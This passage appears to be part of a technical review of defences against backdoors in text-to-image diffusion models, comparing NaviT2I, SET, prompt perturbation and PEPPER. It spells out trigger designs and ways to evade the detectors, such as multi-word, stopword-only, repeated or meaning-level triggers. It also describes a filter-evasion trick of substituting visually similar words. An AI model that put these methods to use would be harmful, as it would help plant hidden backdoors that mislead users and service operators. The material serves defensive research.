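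Zhai and colleagues chose the multiplier 1.2 by comparing accuracy on the attacks in their tests, so the choice wasn't entirely independent of them. The multiplier had little effect on average accuracy, which was 89.2% at 1.1, 89.3% at 1.2 and 88.9% at 1.3. They report an average of 77.0% at 1.5, but this must be an error because the individual results average about 88.3%. The multiplier had a larger effect on particular attacks. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.5 increased accuracy on whole-prompt Rickrolling from 89.8% to 93.5% but lowered it on EvilEdit from 73.0% to 66.8%.

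They also reused the threshold from their main tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with captions from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for most of the attacks. Average accuracy fell by only a point, to 88.3%. But accuracy on the attribute version of Rickrolling dropped from 91.8% to 83.3%, while the AUROC stayed above 99%. The detector still ranked the prompts almost perfectly, so the threshold must have been in the wrong place.

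Caption length may be the reason. The Flickr captions had about ten tokens besides stopwords, compared with six in MS-COCO. The highest of ten values tends to be further above the average than the highest of six, so longer clean prompts should get higher scores. A defender could avoid this by setting the threshold with prompts as long as those users write.

### What the parts contribute

The finer measurement improved detection more than masking did. When Zhai and colleagues used a prompt's neuron coverage as its score, the AUROC averaged 54.5% over eight attack settings, not much better than guessing. Masking each token and taking the largest change in coverage raised it to 71.1%. The full method, which adds the finer measurement, reached 96.3%.

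The choice of layers mattered for some attacks. Stable Diffusion's denoising network shrinks the picture in a series of down blocks, processes it in a middle block, and enlarges it again in up blocks. Zhai and colleagues measured different parts of the network separately on three attacks. On VillanDiffusion's "mignneko", every choice gave an AUROC of 99.9%. The AUROCs for the other two attacks varied:

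| Layers | EvilEdit | BadT2I, invisible character | Average of all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.5% | 97.0% | 94.1% |
| Attention layers only | 87.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| Convolutional layers only | 82.6% | 97.9% | 93.5% |
| Up blocks | 84.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% |
| Middle block | 76.3% | 96.6% | 90.9% |
| Down blocks | 88.3% | 75.9% | 88.0% |

Using all the layers is barely better on average than using only the attention layers, and neither is best for every attack. The down blocks are the best choice for EvilEdit and the worst for BadT2I. A defender who doesn't know the attack has good reason to measure all the layers, because that avoids the worst results.

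The choice of the 75th percentile has little effect on detection. Averaging all the values in step 5 gave an AUROC of 96.0%, compared with 96.3% for the chosen rule. Leaving out only the largest value, or everything from the 50th percentile up, gave AUROCs between these two. In the "latte" example, averaging everything would lower the triggered score from 4.0 to about 2.4 and the clean score from 1.3 to about 1.2, so the triggered prompt would still score higher.

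### Triggers with several tokens

Because NaviT2I masks one token at a time, an attacker might try to evade it by spreading the trigger over several tokens. Zhai and colleagues argue that the effect of such a trigger is still concentrated in a few tokens, and that attackers usually need the backdoor to activate only when all the tokens are present. EvilEdit, for example, uses the trigger "beautiful cat". If "beautiful" alone activated the backdoor, it would affect many innocent prompts and people would notice. Masking either word should therefore switch the backdoor off and cause a large reaction.

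Their results support this for short triggers. The software splits "mignneko" into two tokens, "mign" and "neko", and NaviT2I detected it almost perfectly. BadT2I's sentence "I like this photo." was harder to detect, with an AUROC of 89.7% compared with 97.0% for the invisible character. Zhai and colleagues argue that this backdoor is less practical for an attacker because its patch sometimes appears for clean prompts too. Those patches suggest that the backdoor may not require the complete sentence. If the patch still appears when one word is missing, masking that word will cause little reaction.

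The scoring rule could also make long triggers harder to catch. Suppose three of a prompt's six tokens belong to the trigger, and the values are (0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 3.8, 4.0, 4.2). The 75th percentile is 3.95, so the 3.8 is counted as ordinary and raises the average of the ordinary values to 1.7. The score is then about 2.5, but it would be 4.2 if the average included only the three non-trigger tokens. This is probably not the main problem with the sentence trigger, though, because leaving out everything from the 50th percentile up raised its AUROC only from 89.7% to 90.2%.

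Repeating a trigger might also defeat the method, and the argument that all the tokens must be present does not apply to this case. If a prompt contains "kitty" twice, masking one leaves the other, so the backdoor may stay active in every masked version of the prompt. The Rickrolling prompt in the switching experiment contains the trigger character four times. If the detection tests used similar prompts, the high scores on Rickrolling would mean that a few repetitions aren't enough to defeat the method.

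Triggers that don't depend on particular tokens pose a more basic difficulty for NaviT2I. Wang and colleagues classify IBA's trigger as syntax, and a sentence can keep its structure when one noun is removed. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* lists NaviT2I among the detectors that struggle when the trigger is a meaning. In Zhai and colleagues' own tests, attacks designed to evade NaviT2I either failed to plant a reliable backdoor or remained easy to detect.

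The padding token might distort the result, because a model could react to padding in the middle of a sentence for reasons unrelated to the missing word. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics* raises this concern about using any single substitute. To find the trigger in a suspicious prompt, its method replaces each word with several words that carry little meaning and takes the median result. It chooses substitutes that barely affect the scores of clean prompts. NaviT2I could do the same, but each extra substitute would need another denoising step for every masked token.

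### Leaving out stopwords

NaviT2I never masks stopwords, so it cannot directly measure the effect of a trigger made of them. Zhai and colleagues consider such triggers impractical because stopwords appear in so many ordinary prompts. A backdoor triggered by "the" would activate constantly and soon be discovered.

This argument is good for a single-stopword trigger but weaker for a rare combination such as "of by the". Each of those words is common, but few people would write them in that order. If the backdoor required all three, as Zhai and colleagues expect of triggers with several tokens, it would rarely activate by accident. NaviT2I would mask only the other words in the prompt and might find nothing unusual. Zhai and colleagues did not test a trigger made entirely of stopwords.

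In the sentence trigger, for example, NaviT2I can mask only "like", "photo" and perhaps the full stop, because "I" and "this" are on most lists of stopwords. A defender could avoid this by masking every token, but that would require one more denoising step for each stopword in the prompt.

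## SET: scaling attention and comparing with clean prompts

SET keeps the prompt unchanged and multiplies the scores inside the model's attention layers by several factors. It then measures how much the layers' output changes and compares the result with measurements from clean prompts. NaviT2I also makes a change and measures its effect, but it removes one word from the prompt at a time, so it can miss a trigger that still works after any single word is removed.

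*Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, the April 2026 paper that proposes SET, focuses mainly on triggers that read like normal language, such as IBA's sentence structures. A defender who watches the model run normally may find nothing odd about them, but the backdoor must still have changed how the model turns text into a picture. The paper hypothesizes that this change becomes visible when the defender makes attention much weaker or stronger than usual.

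### SCALE-UP, a forerunner for image classifiers

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to image classifiers. It multiplied a picture's pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capping the results at full brightness, and scored the picture by the fraction of these five copies that kept the original label. A high score is suspicious. In classifiers with a backdoor, confidence in the original label fell for clean pictures as the factor increased, but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones.

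On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, SCALE-UP had an average AUROC of 92.8% across six attacks, compared with 75.8% for STRIP. The gap was largest for triggers that affect the whole picture. For example, SCALE-UP reached 91.8% on WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, while STRIP did no better than guessing.

Guo and colleagues also proved a theorem, but it covers only a simplified classifier trained on almost as many triggered pictures as clean ones. The method worked far outside those conditions. When only 0.4% of the training pictures contained the trigger, the AUROC for successful triggers was still above 95%.

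They then simulated an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the classifier to label brightened triggered pictures correctly. This reduced the AUROC to 46.7%, but also made the trigger fail when a little random noise was added. An attacker could try something similar against SET by training the model so that triggered prompts respond to scaling as clean ones do.

*IBD-PSC* (2024) perturbed the classifier instead of the picture, by amplifying the parameters of selected layers. Like SCALE-UP, it identified triggered pictures by their stable predictions. SET cannot rely on stability, because a trigger can make attention either more or less sensitive to scaling, depending on the attack.

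### What the factors do to attention

If S stands for the attention scores, QKᵀ/√d, and V for the tokens' values as before, a scaling factor λ changes the layer's output to

R(λ) = softmax(λS) V

A factor of 1 gives the ordinary output. Suppose a region has scores of 2 for "boat", 1 for "lake" and 0 for "sunset". Its attention weights are then:

| Factor λ | boat | lake | sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
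| 0.2 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A small factor spreads attention more evenly over the words, and a large one gives nearly all of it to the word with the highest score. Factors of 7 and 20 produce almost the same weights here because the scores are far apart. If successive scores differed by only 0.1, a factor of 7 would give each word about twice the weight of the next, and a factor of 20 would give it about seven times the weight.

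We can compare this clean prompt with a triggered one in which the trigger scores 5 and two other words score 0. To keep the calculation short, we treat the output as the weight on the highest-scoring word.

| Prompt | Output at 0.2 | Output at 1 | Output at 7 | Squared change at 0.2 | Squared change at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.402 | 0.665 | 0.999 | 0.069 | 0.111 |
| Triggered | 0.576 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.169 | 0.0002 |

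The triggered prompt reacts more strongly to the small factor but hardly at all to the large one, because the trigger already has nearly all the attention. A backdoor that spreads attention over a whole sentence could have the opposite effect. SET therefore records the responses to several factors and learns which combinations are normal.

### From responses to a list of numbers

SET measures a prompt's responses as follows:

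1. Run the first five denoising steps normally. Record the cross-attention output in the down and up blocks of the denoising network, using only the layers that divide the picture into 16 × 16 regions.
2. Repeat these steps with the attention scores multiplied by 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 in turn, which brings the total to 30 denoising steps.
3. For each factor, step and layer, calculate the mean squared difference between the scaled and the normal output.
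4. Put all these numbers into one list.

Five factors and five steps give 25 numbers for each layer. SET standardises each number by subtracting its average over the clean prompts and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the layers with the biggest responses don't dominate the comparison.

In step 2, SET also scales self-attention, through which regions of the picture exchange information. It doesn't measure the output of the self-attention layers, but scaling them spreads the disturbance through the network, which should make the differences in the cross-attention output larger.

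### A sphere around the clean prompts

Next, a small neural network called the encoder turns each list into a shorter one, z, which can be treated as a point in space. SET trains the encoder on 1,000 clean prompts so that their points lie close together, then draws a sphere around them. It flags a new prompt if its point falls outside the sphere.

This is one-class learning, in which a detector sees only normal examples and treats anything too different as suspicious. SET uses a training objective from Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*. Leaving out a term that keeps the encoder's weights small, the objective is to choose the encoder and the radius R so as to minimise

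R² + (1/(νN)) Σᵢ max(0, ‖zᵢ − c‖² − R²)

Here N is the number of clean prompts, zᵢ is the point for prompt i, and c is the centre of the sphere. The first term favours a small sphere. The second penalises each clean prompt outside it, and the penalty grows with the prompt's distance from the centre.

The number ν, between 0 and 1, sets the share of clean prompts that may stay outside the sphere. If ν is 0.05 and there are 1,000 prompts, νN is 50. Increasing R² by 0.01 then adds 0.01 to the first term and subtracts 0.01/50 from the second for every prompt still outside. With 60 prompts outside, the second term falls by 0.012, so a larger sphere reduces the total. With 40 outside, it falls by only 0.008, so the sphere should shrink. The radius therefore settles where about 50 prompts, or 5%, are outside.

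The allowance keeps a few unusual prompts from inflating the sphere. It also means SET should flag about 5% of the clean prompts it was trained on. The rate for new clean prompts may be higher, since the encoder was trained to pull those particular prompts into the sphere.

SET gets the centre by averaging the points for the clean prompts, discarding a small share of the most distant ones and averaging again. It then keeps the centre fixed while training the encoder. Ruff and colleagues explain that if training could also move the centre, the encoder could send every prompt to the same point and shrink the radius to zero. This would minimise the objective, but the detector would be unable to distinguish backdoored prompts from clean ones.

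They show that this collapse can happen even with a fixed centre if the encoder has bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. They therefore advise leaving them out.

A partial collapse could also hurt detection. The objective uses no triggered prompts, so it doesn't train the encoder to preserve the differences that distinguish them from clean ones. For example, if clean prompts vary a lot in their response to a scaling factor of 20, the encoder can tighten the sphere by discarding that response, even if it is the one a trigger changes most.

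### What the theorem proves

*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* supports the method with a theorem about one cross-attention layer at one denoising step. Let D(λ) be the mean squared change in the layer's output, averaged over all the clean prompts or all the triggered ones. For λ close to 1, the theorem gives

D(λ) ≈ Γ(λ − 1)²

The coefficient Γ measures how sensitive the output is to scaling at λ = 1. The square appears because the output changes in proportion to a small change in λ, and the calculation squares that change in output. If clean and triggered prompts have different coefficients, the theorem implies that their average responses differ for every λ close enough to 1, except 1 itself.

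The proof is sound, but the theorem assumes that the coefficients differ. It gives no reason why a backdoor should change them. For a region that attends to only two tokens, with scores a and b, weights p₁ and p₂ and single-number values v₁ and v₂, the paper derives the sensitivity

dR/dλ = p₁p₂(a − b)(v₁ − v₂)

Squaring this gives the coefficient for a single prompt, so a backdoor can change it through either the scores or the values. But attention can change without changing the coefficient much. Increasing the difference between the scores from 1 to 2.2 shifts the weights from 73% and 27% to 90% and 10%, but p₁p₂(a − b) only rises from 0.197 to 0.198.

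Different coefficients would also prove little. Even without triggers, two groups of prompts, such as one about animals and one about kitchens, will almost never have exactly the same average sensitivity. A difference in averages also doesn't show how much the groups overlap. If the average responses are 0.10 and 0.11 but individual prompts range from 0.05 to 0.15 in both groups, a detector can hardly tell the groups apart.

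SET's scaling factors are another problem because none of them is close to 1. In the boat example, Γ is about 0.08, so the formula predicts a squared change of 0.051 at λ = 0.2, not far from the true value of 0.069. At λ = 7 it predicts 2.9, but the true value is 0.11. At λ = 20 it predicts 29, which is impossible because attention weights can't exceed 1. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* acknowledges that the formula may not be accurate for such factors and presents them as a practical way to strengthen the effect.

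The theorem also assumes that the scores S stay fixed as λ changes. In SET, scaling one layer changes the unfinished picture that later layers receive, which changes their scores. SET scales self-attention in order to spread the disturbance this way.

So the experiments have to show that individual clean and triggered prompts, not only their group averages, respond differently when attention is scaled by factors far from 1, and that an encoder trained only on clean prompts preserves the difference. The paper's plots for Rickrolling and IBA show distinct response curves for clean and triggered prompts. Across five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SET had an average AUROC of 95.1%, nine points above the next-best detector, DAA-S, and its largest lead was on IBA.

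### The ablations

The paper also changed one part of SET at a time. Every change lowered the average AUROC, most of them drastically:

| Part changed | Default | AUROC with other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Down and up blocks | All layers 64.7%; up only 56.0%; middle only 53.9%; down only 57.9% |
| Self-attention | Scaled | Not scaled 33.8% |
| Factors | 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10, 20 | Only small ones 34.3%; only large ones 77.6% |
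| Clean prompts | 1,000 | 600: 37.8%; 800: 61.8%; 1,200: 44.5%; 1,500: 70.1% |
| Denoising steps | First five | 1: 14.3%; 3: 42.0%; 7: 68.3%; 9: 30.8% |

Small factors (0.15 to 0.35) and large factors (5 to 20) seem to complement each other, as in the triggered example above. The large factors were far more useful alone than the small ones.

SET did worse than guessing when it scaled only cross-attention, the case the theorem describes, which further weakens the link with the theorem. The paper suggests that scaling self-attention as well reveals how the disturbance spreads through the picture. That is plausible, but it would mean that the main source of SET's accuracy is something its theory doesn't cover.

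Changing where the factor is applied made a similar difference. Multiplying the attention weights after the softmax, instead of the scores before it, reduced the AUROC to 45.7%. This makes sense, because the words then keep the same shares of attention and the layer's output becomes λ times as large. Apart from effects passed on from other layers, all five factors give the same measurement, multiplied by 0.64, 0.49, 36, 81 and 361, and standardising removes those differences. The AUROC also fell to 37.5% when SET scaled the scores before the softmax but measured the attention weights without multiplying them by V.

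The timing results are harder to interpret. It is unclear whether 1, 3, 7 and 9 refer to single steps or to the number of steps from the start. The paper explains that the prompt has more influence early on, but that measurements from the first steps are unstable and carry over poorly from one attack to another. However, an AUROC of 14.3% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Triggered prompts usually lay closer to the centre than clean ones, so a detector that flags distant points would tend to flag the clean prompts instead.

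The most surprising result is that adding 200 clean prompts to the default 1,000 halved the AUROC. The paper attributes this to the greater variety of the prompts, which it says enlarges the clean region. But a larger radius alone can't lower the AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks prompts by distance. The extra variety would also have to change the encoder or the centre. The explanation also doesn't account for the rise to 70.1% with 1,500 prompts, which should be even more varied.

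Unstable training would fit this pattern better. The encoder might learn to keep useful differences in one run and discard them in another, depending on the sample of prompts and the random starting weights. The paper gives only one result for each setting, so we can't tell how much of the variation is chance. A simple test would be to train SET several times on different samples of 1,000 clean prompts.

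The default settings also gave the best results on the attacks in the main comparison, so 95.1% may be optimistic for attacks that weren't used to choose them. A defender who has only clean prompts cannot choose settings this way, because computing an AUROC also requires triggered prompts. *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks* (2023) describes this as a general problem for detectors of this kind and warns that a detector can have a low training error and still detect poorly.

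In other fields, Ruff and colleagues' method has been sensitive to its settings in some cases but not others. On a standard network-intrusion dataset, *Detecting Anomalies Through Contrast in Heterogeneous Data* (2021) found that its performance varied significantly with ν, even within the recommended range of 0.01 to 0.1. But in a search for signs of new physics, *Sensitivity to New Physics Phenomena in Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that the number of dimensions in the encoder's output made little difference. So one-class learning isn't always this fragile, and SET's trouble may come from its particular measurements or encoder.

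### Other models and another way to use clean prompts

SET's choice of layers depends on the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model in the paper's main experiments. For a transformer-based model such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, a defender would need to choose new layers. The best scaling factors and number of clean prompts might change too.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* also trains a detector only on clean prompts, but doesn't disturb the model. At each denoising step, it summarises the attention maps, the latent and the predicted noise with a fixed set of measures, such as how concentrated the attention is. A small network learns to predict how these measures change by the next step. For a new prompt, the method averages the prediction errors over short stretches of denoising steps and uses the highest average as the score.

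The measures are fixed, so training can't shrink them to a single point, as SET's encoder could. A defender can also test the predictor on clean prompts it hasn't seen, but good predictions there don't guarantee that triggers will stand out.

In the paper's theoretical argument, if the predictor's error on a normal step is at most η and a trigger disturbs the step by δ, the error on the triggered prompt is at least δ − η. The triggered error is certain to exceed the clean error only if δ is more than twice η. For example, with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, clean errors are at most 0.1 and triggered errors are at least 0.2. With δ = 0.15, a triggered error could be as low as 0.05, and the prompt could pass as clean.

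## Rewriting every prompt instead of detecting triggers

To keep a backdoor hidden, an attacker has to make the model react to the trigger but not to ordinary prompts that resemble it. If "beautiful car" produces a dog, "nice car" must still produce a car, or users will soon notice. Because the trigger depends on specific wording, a service could disable many triggers by slightly rewording every prompt before generating a picture.

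A service that rewrites every prompt wouldn't have to decide which ones are suspicious, so it would need no threshold, reference set or access to the model's weights. It would never reject an innocent prompt, and someone who had pasted in a trigger by accident would still get roughly the picture they wanted, whereas a detector would refuse the prompt. UFID also alters prompts, but only to test them. It is difficult to find changes that break the trigger but keep the user's meaning.

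### Look-alike letters, synonyms and typos

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, proposed a defence called textual perturbation, which makes small edits to every prompt. Take the prompt "a beautiful car on a road", where the o in "road" is Cyrillic. Either that letter or the phrase "beautiful car" could be a trigger, depending on the model. The defence has three kinds of edit:

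1. **Look-alike replacement.** A dictionary maps foreign characters to the English letters they resemble. The Cyrillic o becomes a Latin one, and the prompt looks the same as before.
2. **Word replacement.** The software swaps some words for synonyms, which it finds by looking for nearby words in an embedding space. "Car" might become "automobile". Alternatively, it translates some words, which could give "a beautiful coche on a road".
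3. **Random character edits.** The software deletes, inserts or swaps letters, giving, for example, "a beautful car on a road".

The first edit doesn't harm English prompts, but it could garble Russian ones, which are properly written in Cyrillic letters. The other two edits can change the generated image.

Chew and colleagues tested the defence on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They counted an attack as successful if CLIP classified the picture as the attacker's target. They measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of a set of generated pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID is better.

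| Attack | Trigger | Success before | Success after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Odia character like o | 100% | 0% | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| Rickrolling | Armenian character like o | 100% | 0% | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% | 28.9 | 22.7 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 100% | 30% | 38.7 | 26.1 |
| Personalization | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 38.0 | 31.1 |
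| Personalization | "[V]" | 100% | 0% | 41.9 | 31.1 |

The success rates are impressive for such a simple method. The quality scores are odd because FID improved for every trigger, which would suggest that misspelled prompts produce better pictures. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign that the damage to the prompts' meaning was acceptable. But FID doesn't compare a picture with its prompt. A realistic photo of the wrong person counts as much as one of the right person, so the scores are weak evidence that users got what they asked for.

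The defence also needed more knowledge of the attack than the basic idea suggests, because Chew and colleagues chose different settings for each attack. Against Rickrolling, they edited half the words and limited how far each could move from its original meaning. Against "latte coffee", they edited every word with no such limit. They used synonyms only against "mignneko" and didn't use translation in these tests. They think one group of settings could work for every attack, but left finding it to later work.

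### Why a typo can disarm a backdoor

Chew and colleagues offer two explanations. The first concerns distances between text embeddings and applies to backdoors that change the embeddings, such as Rickrolling and the personalization attack. In their two-dimensional plots, the embedding of "beautiful car" lay close to those of variants such as "beautiful automobile" before the personalization attack. Afterwards, it lay next to "chow chow", the attacker's target, but the variants had not moved with it. Replacing the trigger with one of these variants therefore restores the original meaning.

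For Rickrolling, the trigger character wasn't close to the ordinary Latin letter even before the attack. Replacing it with that letter works here because the attack never linked the letter to the target.

VillanDiffusion leaves the text encoder untouched, so Chew and colleagues looked for the second explanation in its attention maps. With the trigger intact, the other words' maps came to resemble the trigger's, as in the assimilation T2IShield describes. After the edits, they no longer did. This confirms that the backdoor stayed inactive, but it doesn't really explain why, since a normal picture should come with normal maps anyway.

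The personalization backdoor produced no assimilation even when it worked. A detector that relies on assimilation would probably miss it, but a typo still stops it.

### Later tests of the edits

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found much more damage to the pictures when they tested the edits for *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences. On a VillanDiffusion model with the trigger "latte coffee", FID got worse by about 110 points. The average squared pixel difference from the attacker's target rose by only 0.08, half the increase from T2IShield's model editing. Lin and colleagues describe the performance of current defences as limited. It is unclear why their FID result differs so much from the original one, though they may have used stronger edits.

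In *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that strong prompt edits cut the CLIP score of clean pictures from 23.4 to 13.3, yet their own attack, IBA, still succeeded 35.5% of the time.

### PEPPER: different words for the same look

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, November 2025), from the group behind the 2024 defence, uses two observations to motivate a replacement for random edits. First, a backdoor can also affect phrases close in meaning to the trigger, so swapping in a synonym may not stop it. In a model with the EvilEdit trigger "beautiful cat", for example, "pretty neko" also produced the attacker's zebra. Second, several attacks work less well in long prompts.

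PEPPER therefore replaces the prompt with a longer one that describes something similar in appearance but distant in meaning. For example, "latte" might become "beige beverage". The idea comes from a method for getting past safety filters, in which a user who wants a picture of blood asks for watermelon juice instead.

The procedure is short:

1. The service sends the user's prompt to a language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, with a fixed instruction.
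2. The instruction asks for "sensory synonyms", which are words that differ in meaning but should produce the same visual impression.
3. It also asks for a slightly longer caption, with small, unobtrusive details that fit the original.
4. The image model generates a picture from the new caption and never receives the original.

Rewriting turned the prompt "A photo of beautiful car" into a caption about a stunning metallic chariot with glossy paint, parked on a city street. In another prompt, it turned a bathroom sink with a large mirror into a porcelain washbasin with a generous glass panel and removed the trigger "[V]" from the end.

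Chew and colleagues tested short prompts of the form "a photo of" plus the trigger, and long prompts made from 100 MS-COCO captions. These are the attack success rates according to CLIP:

| Attack | Trigger | Short, no defence | Short, PEPPER | Long, no defence | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Odia character | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Rickrolling | Armenian character | 100% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
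| Personalization | "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Personalization | "[V]" | 100% | 1% | 21% | 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 97% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| VillanDiffusion | "sks" | 56% | 0% | 43% | 3% |
| VillanDiffusion | "[V]" | 100% | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 100% | 32% | 2% | 3% |
| EvilEdit | "mb pen" | 100% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

PEPPER almost eliminates Rickrolling and the personalization backdoor, but it clearly fails on "latte coffee". The long-prompt results for EvilEdit don't show whether PEPPER works against it, because that attack had already failed without a defence. Results were similar when Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, did the rewriting, including a 74% attack success rate for "latte coffee" in long prompts. A service could therefore run the rewriter itself instead of sending its users' prompts to an outside company.

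To check CLIP's labels, three people judged 200 of the pictures made with PEPPER, and the labels matched the majority judgment on 99% of them. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds because, according to the table, only about 12% of the long-prompt pictures showed the target, so always answering "no target" would have matched the majority about 88% of the time.

### Why text-encoder backdoors are easiest to break

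Once a Rickrolling or personalization trigger is removed from the prompt, the text encoder produces normal embeddings and the denoising network generates a normal image. Chew and colleagues argue that attacks on the denoising network often also respond to prompts similar in meaning to the trigger, so rewriting is less likely to avoid them.

A trigger's meaning may also affect whether rewriting removes it. The language model can drop "sks" from a caption about skiers because it has no obvious place there, but a faithful rewrite would keep the meaning of "latte coffee". When Chew and colleagues added "latte coffee" to a caption about a stone tower, the new caption included a cup of creamy, caramel-coloured steamed milk. This still describes a latte, and the denoising network may treat it as one.

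An attacker can exploit this by choosing a common phrase as the trigger. The semantic-level attack described earlier uses a meaning as its trigger, so any rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves the trigger. PEPPER might defeat such an attack by moving the prompt far enough from its original meaning, but it would then risk changing what the user asked for.

Chew and colleagues explain the effect of length with a simple calculation. If M tokens receive equal attention, each gets 1/M of the total, so going from 5 tokens to 25 cuts the trigger's share from 20% to 4%. However, a strong trigger doesn't necessarily get an equal share. Prompts are also padded to 77 tokens, so a longer prompt changes only how many of those tokens carry useful content. "Latte coffee" worked on every long prompt, which equal shares wouldn't predict.

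EvilEdit's failure on long prompts may have another cause. When an unrelated caption comes before "beautiful cat", CLIP gives the phrase a different embedding from the one the attacker used to edit the weights.

### How much of the user's prompt survives

Chew and colleagues also compared PEPPER with simpler ways of rewriting, using short prompts with the EvilEdit trigger "mb pen":

| Defence | Attack success (CLIP) | FID |
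|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.1 |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 100% | 11.2 |
| Synonyms for half the words | 100% | 36.6 |
| Synonyms for every word | 100% | 48.6 |
| The 2024 edits | 63% | 85.1 |
| PEPPER | 1% | 38.0 |

The paraphrase preserved image quality but left the backdoor intact. The 2024 edits weakened the backdoor but reduced image quality the most, probably because changing one letter can turn "pen" into "pan" or "cat" into "car". PEPPER did much better than either, though it still raised FID considerably. On long prompts, where the original caption leaves less room for variation, its FID was about 8 to 10 points worse than with no defence.

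Chew and colleagues attribute the higher FID mainly to harmless differences in style, such as lighting and composition. This is plausible for "a photo of a beautiful car", which many different pictures would satisfy. But neither of the group's papers reports a score for how well each picture matches the user's original prompt, and some of PEPPER's own examples worryingly seem to change what the user asked for. "A photo of sks" became a photograph of sporting rifles, presumably because SKS is also the name of a rifle. A caption about photos of a person on a bed, with "beautiful cat" added, appears beside a rewrite about a wooden workstation and an elegant feline. Unless the paper paired the wrong captions, the rewrite dropped both the person and the bed.

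Even a good rewrite can frustrate someone who chose their words carefully. For example, a designer who needs a picture of a car may not want the prompt changed to ask for a chariot.

Rewriting also may not remove the trigger. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that write chip-design code, found that GPT-5 sometimes kept trigger words when translating or paraphrasing a request. This should happen less often with PEPPER than with ordinary paraphrasing, because PEPPER includes an instruction to choose semantically distant words.

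### Damage around the target

In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) raise the separate objection that a backdoor in the text encoder can spoil the results of prompts that contain no trigger. They planted a Rickrolling backdoor that makes pictures black-and-white when the trigger appears. Without the trigger, the altered model sometimes drew a cat in colour when the prompt asked for a black-and-white photo.

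They measured how much the backdoor changes the embedding of a prompt x with a drift score:

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoor(x))

Here f_clean and f_backdoor are the text encoders before and after the attack, and cos is cosine similarity. A score of 0 means the embedding still points in the same direction. The test used 120 prompts about black-and-white photos and 120 similar prompts with neutral words such as "photo". The average drift was 9.4 times as high for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.2 when the target was a blurry style and 1.5 when it was a dog.

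The affected prompts are close in meaning to the attacker's target, whereas PEPPER's first observation concerns phrases close to the trigger. Chen and Zhu explain the damage with an approximation for a prompt at a small distance δ from the target x₀:

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + Jδ

Δf is the change in the embedding, and J describes how quickly that change grows as the prompt moves away from the target. Training moves triggered prompts towards the target and is meant to keep clean embeddings in place. The target therefore barely moves, but J can be large, so nearby prompts can move more. If the target moves by 0.01 and J multiplies distances by 0.3, a prompt 0.5 away can move by up to 0.16. The approximation doesn't prove that J must be large, but the reported measurements around the style targets agree with it.

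CLIP's measure of agreement between picture and prompt also fell by as much as a third for black-and-white prompts, but stayed about the same for neutral ones. Standard quality tests miss this because few of their captions ask for the target style. But with a dog as the target, Chen and Zhu found no significant difference in picture-prompt agreement between related and unrelated prompts. A personalization backdoor that learned only one new word also did little harm.

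PEPPER probably can't repair this damage. A rewriter might replace "black and white" in "a black and white photo of a cat" with "grayscale" or "monochrome", but both words were also in the affected group of descriptions. Chen and Zhu criticise PEPPER for concentrating on triggers, but they did not test it.

Chew and colleagues acknowledge that PEPPER leaves the backdoor in the model. They say this is deliberate, so that customers without access to the weights can protect themselves, and they suggest combining PEPPER with a method that edits the model, such as T2IShield. But Chen and Zhu had already argued that erasing a trigger changes only that trigger's representation and leaves the rest of the encoder distorted. They propose retraining the encoder to match a clean copy on a wide range of prompts, which requires having a clean copy.

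A detector wouldn't repair the encoder either, since clean prompts would still go to the same model. But an alarm could lead the service to replace the model, which would fix both problems.

### A defence without an alarm

A service that rewrites every prompt may never find out that its model has a backdoor. It would then have no reason to switch models or to warn the repository it downloaded from, so other people would go on downloading the same weights. The service also doesn't learn what the trigger is, so it can't erase the trigger from the model. If it later lets customers turn off rewriting to get more exact control, the backdoor works again.

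Someone who sends triggers on purpose can also keep resubmitting them. The 2024 edits are random and let about 30% of "mignneko" prompts through. If each attempt is independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). A service with a detector might notice the repeated attempts and block the account.

Rewriting is also hard to compare with detection because it doesn't judge whether a prompt contains a trigger, so researchers can't measure its detection accuracy. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* scores defences by detection accuracy and includes UFID, T2IShield and NaviT2I, but neither rewriting method.

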